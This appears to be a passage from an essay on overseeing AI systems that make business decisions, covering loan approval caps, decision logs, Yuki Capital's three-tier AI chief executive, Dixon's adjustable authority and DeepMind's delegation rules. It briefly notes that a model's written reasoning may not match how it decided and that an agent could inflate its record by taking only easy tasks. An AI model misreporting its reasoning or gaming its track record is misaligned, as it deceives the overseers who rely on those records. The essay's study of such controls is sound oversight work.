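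Requiring approval for large loans makes sense because they account for a large share of the money lent. If the 300 loans above $2,500 average $8,000, they make up 3% of the loans and 30% of the money. An hour spent reviewing them could prevent up to $240 of losses, compared with about $70 for small loans. The $2,500 limit has to apply to everything a merchant owes, or the system could lend her $2,500 twice without approval.

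Appeals and sampling catch different mistakes. A merchant who is refused a loan has a reason to complain, but one who gets a loan she can't afford usually doesn't complain until it is too late. A merchant who never sees an offer may not know there is anything to appeal, so the company would have to let any merchant ask why she hasn't received one. Whoever hears an appeal also has to actually review the decision, and Uber couldn't show that its team in Kraków had done so.

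Rollback, or undoing a decision, works much better for some tasks than for others. A company can restore yesterday's prices in a minute, but it can't recover a loan that a merchant has already spent. Tomašev and colleagues would let software retry a reversible task after a failure, but would stop an irreversible, high-stakes task or pass it to a person.

### Logs that someone can check

Yuki Capital, a small holding company that runs software products and content sites, made Anthropic's Claude its chief executive on 22 January 2026 and keeps a log of the AI system's decisions. Each entry gives the date, the decision-maker, the context, the options considered, the decision, the reasons, the expected outcome and any lessons, according to the copy of the company's first essay on the experiment held in Dark Factory KB, an online knowledge base about companies run with AI agents. The expected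 outcome is especially useful because a reviewer can later compare it with what happened. Yuki Capital reviews its decisions after 30 days, according to Dark Factory KB's *Compiled Sources Index*.

Written reasons can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. Tomašev and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match how it reached its answer. So the loan company should also log the data the system used, the model version and the lending rule in force. Staff could then rerun a disputed decision with one detail changed, such as the merchant's postcode, and see whether the answer changes.

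A session at Anthropic's 2026 developer conference in San Francisco went further and presented a single log of a company's coding sessions, chat messages and calls, which Claude uses to guide product roadmaps "with real authority". Entries can only be added, so nobody could quietly rewrite the log. That could help hold the system to account, but someone would still need to read the log without relying on Claude to summarise it.

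### Yuki Capital's three tiers

Yuki Capital also has a written file that sorts decision rights into three tiers. The AI may analyse, document and organise its own work without asking. It proposes product strategy, which the founder approves or refuses. Only the founder may decide anything that involves money, live code or customers. The first essay, written in the AI's voice two weeks in, described the AI as "autonomous on thinking, not on doing" and put its autonomy at about 15%, without explaining the figure. Although its title was chief executive, the AI had less authority than Luna, the agent at Andon Market, which could spend money and hire people.

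The founder has since widened that authority one task at a time. Yuki Capital's *Yukicapital Board Review 3* (2026) describes three programs that now run on a schedule:

- Every night, one looks for newly released AI models and proposes code to add them to a product.
- Every morning, another reads the error logs and puts repairs straight into the live software, but it may change only the code that handles errors.
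- Once a week, a third rewrites web pages to attract more visitors from search engines, measures the effect and reverses any change that made things worse.

According to Dark Factory KB, the company records each power that passes from the founder to the AI. Without this record, which takes little effort to keep, a founder who approves everything for six months may hand over real authority without noticing.

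The loan company couldn't copy these tiers directly, because every loan involves money and all 10,000 would go to the founder. The company would need to divide decisions by size and by how easily it could reverse them.

Tiers also don't protect the founder from his own mistakes. By March the company had logged 77 decisions, and the AI had never objected to one before the founder acted. By April it had recorded five disagreements, all after he had acted. Dark Factory KB's *Yuki AI CEO Factory* (2026) adds that no independent agent checks the AI, so it judges its own work. Yuki Capital is one tiny company describing itself, and its account is better evidence of how such a file works than of whether the AI decides well.

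### Authority that follows the record

A company could let the AI's authority rise and fall automatically instead of moving powers between tiers by hand. Dixon proposes averaging the AI's recommendation with that of an established process, and adjusting the AI's weight as evidence about its reliability arrives. The AI's own confidence doesn't count as evidence, so changing only its stated confidence did not change the weight in his simulations, while more accurate evidence raised it.

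Dixon cuts the weight when a measure called Belief-at-Risk rises. It is

H × (1 + D) × C

where H is how uncertain the company is about current conditions, from 0 to 1, D is how sharply its view has just changed, and C is the loss it expects. Suppose the loan company has long believed that there is a 10% chance of a downturn. It expects to lose $5 million in a downturn and $1 million otherwise. H is 0.47, D is 0 and C is 1.4, so the measure is about 0.66. If bad news raises the chance to 50%, H becomes 1, D 0.51 and C 3, and the measure jumps to about 4.5. The AI would then have less say over lending.

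Oddly, if the company became certain of a downturn, H would be 0 and so would the whole measure, however large the expected loss. Dixon also penalises risk separately and says other formulas could replace this one.

He tested the method on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. The table gives average growth a year.

| Simulated AI | Established process alone | AI alone | Adjustable authority |
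|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Adjustable authority prevented most of the damage from a fragile AI, but reduced annual growth by 2.8 percentage points when the AI was perfect. Dixon also compared it with five simpler rules. It ranked first in three of four settings on his own score, which measures what the method is designed to maximise. On risk-adjusted returns, its average rank only tied with that of a rule that relies on the AI's stated confidence.

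Loans would be a harder test than investments, because a market price changes every day but a loan may take six months to go bad. The AI's authority would depend on loans it had made in different conditions, and that authority might be highest just as a downturn began. The company would also have to keep the established process running, and keep people who understand it, so that it could take authority back from the AI.

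### DeepMind's rules for handing over work

Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving agents more authority as their records improve. New or unreliable agents would face limits on the value of each transaction and compulsory oversight, while trusted ones would work with little intervention. The researchers point out that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A good record on $500 loans is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle $50,000 loans, and the company should keep a separate record for each class of decision.

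Under the framework, a company should also delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely, and should otherwise break it into smaller tasks until someone can. A company can eventually check its loans this way, because merchants either repay or don't. It mostly can't check a product roadmap this way, so under this rule it could delegate parts of the roadmap but not the whole.

After the handover, an agent that passes on part of its work should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. A "circuit breaker" would cancel an agent's permissions if its record suddenly worsened or its behaviour looked suspicious, much like the rule of stopping after six bad loans.

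Long chains of agents make it hard to tell who is responsible. Suppose the lending system asks another firm's agent to estimate a merchant's sales, and that agent buys the estimate from a third agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An AI agent has no money of its own, so its promise is worthless unless a company or an insurer backs it. The framework is an untested design, and many suppliers would probably refuse to accept that liability at current prices.

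### Owners without control

Naming an owner can make accountability worse. Suppose the company puts Priya in charge of merchant loans. She can't change the model, the lending rule or the daily cap, and she needs the chief executive's consent to stop the system. Over a year, the company makes 73,000 bad loans in her name, and she sees about 730 of them in the daily sample.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this position a "moral crumple zone". Someone like Priya takes the blame for a system she barely controls, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Tomašev and colleagues use the term to warn companies against putting people into a chain of decisions merely to take on liability.

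Her record would reveal the problem even though her job title wouldn't. An outsider could ask when she last changed a limit, stopped the system or refused a new version of the model, and whether anyone reversed her decision. UNLEASH makes the related point that information has to reach somebody with both the authority and the responsibility to change course, and that an organisation that separates the two stops correcting itself. If Priya learns of the bad loans but can't change the rule, and the engineers can change the rule but never hear of the loans, the company will keep making bad loans.

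### Who sets the objective

The person with the most control over the loans may never look at one. Suppose the system makes any loan with a positive expected profit. It earns $80 when a merchant repays and loses $400 when the merchant doesn't, so it lends to anyone whose chance of failing to repay is below about 17%. Then an executive who wants growth tells it to count each loan as worth another $60 in future business. The system will now lend to merchants whose chance of failing to repay is as high as about 29%.

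Changing that one number affects thousands of merchants, and ordinary review won't catch it, because a reviewer who opens a loan with a 25% risk will find that the system applied its rule correctly. Appeals won't catch it either, because the new borrowers are glad to have the money. If the log leaves out the objective, it will record 10,000 decisions by the software but omit the executive's decision.

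A company that lets AI make its routine decisions should therefore treat a change to the objective as a core decision. It should record who asked for the change and why, estimate how many decisions it will alter, and require a second person's approval. Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing permission rules as code so that a company can keep and audit every version, and the same method would work for objectives. The board should see each change, because it is the only body inside the company that can overrule a chief executive. Directors also have legal reasons to keep a reporting system.

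### Lost practice and a single point of failure

The loan officers who approve the largest loans learned their trade on small ones. If the AI makes all the small loans, the company will have nobody trained to replace those officers when they retire. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the "paradox of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automation leaves people with only the hardest cases and takes away the routine work that prepared them for those cases. The same could happen to executives. Ewens and Giroud found that companies with more layers of management promoted more people from within, and a company with no middle managers has few jobs in which a future chief executive can practise on smaller decisions.

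Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some work that the AI could do. If trainees decided 100 of the loans each day, at 20 minutes each, that would keep about four of them busy. They would make some mistakes, but the company could compare their decisions with the AI's. Middle managers used to get this practice while doing their jobs, so a flat company has to pay for it separately. Executives could easily cut this spending in a bad year, because the harm would take a decade to appear.

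With one system at the centre, a single fault or break-in can also affect everything at once. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation described months of preparation that included hijacking an internal AI tool. Dark Factory KB notes that all of Yuki Capital's routine scheduled tasks would stop if one automation program failed.

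Middle managers provided some protection against forged instructions, although companies rarely employed them for that purpose. An order to pay out $50 million had to get past several people, any of whom might have phoned to check. A flat company can replace part of that protection with separate controls. The system that approves loans shouldn't hold the credentials that release the money, and a payment above the daily cap should need approval from two people using a different system. The company also needs a simpler fallback, such as its previous scoring method, and staff who have practised switching to it. A payments company can stop lending for a day without much harm but has to keep processing its merchants' card sales, so the two shouldn't depend on the same AI system.
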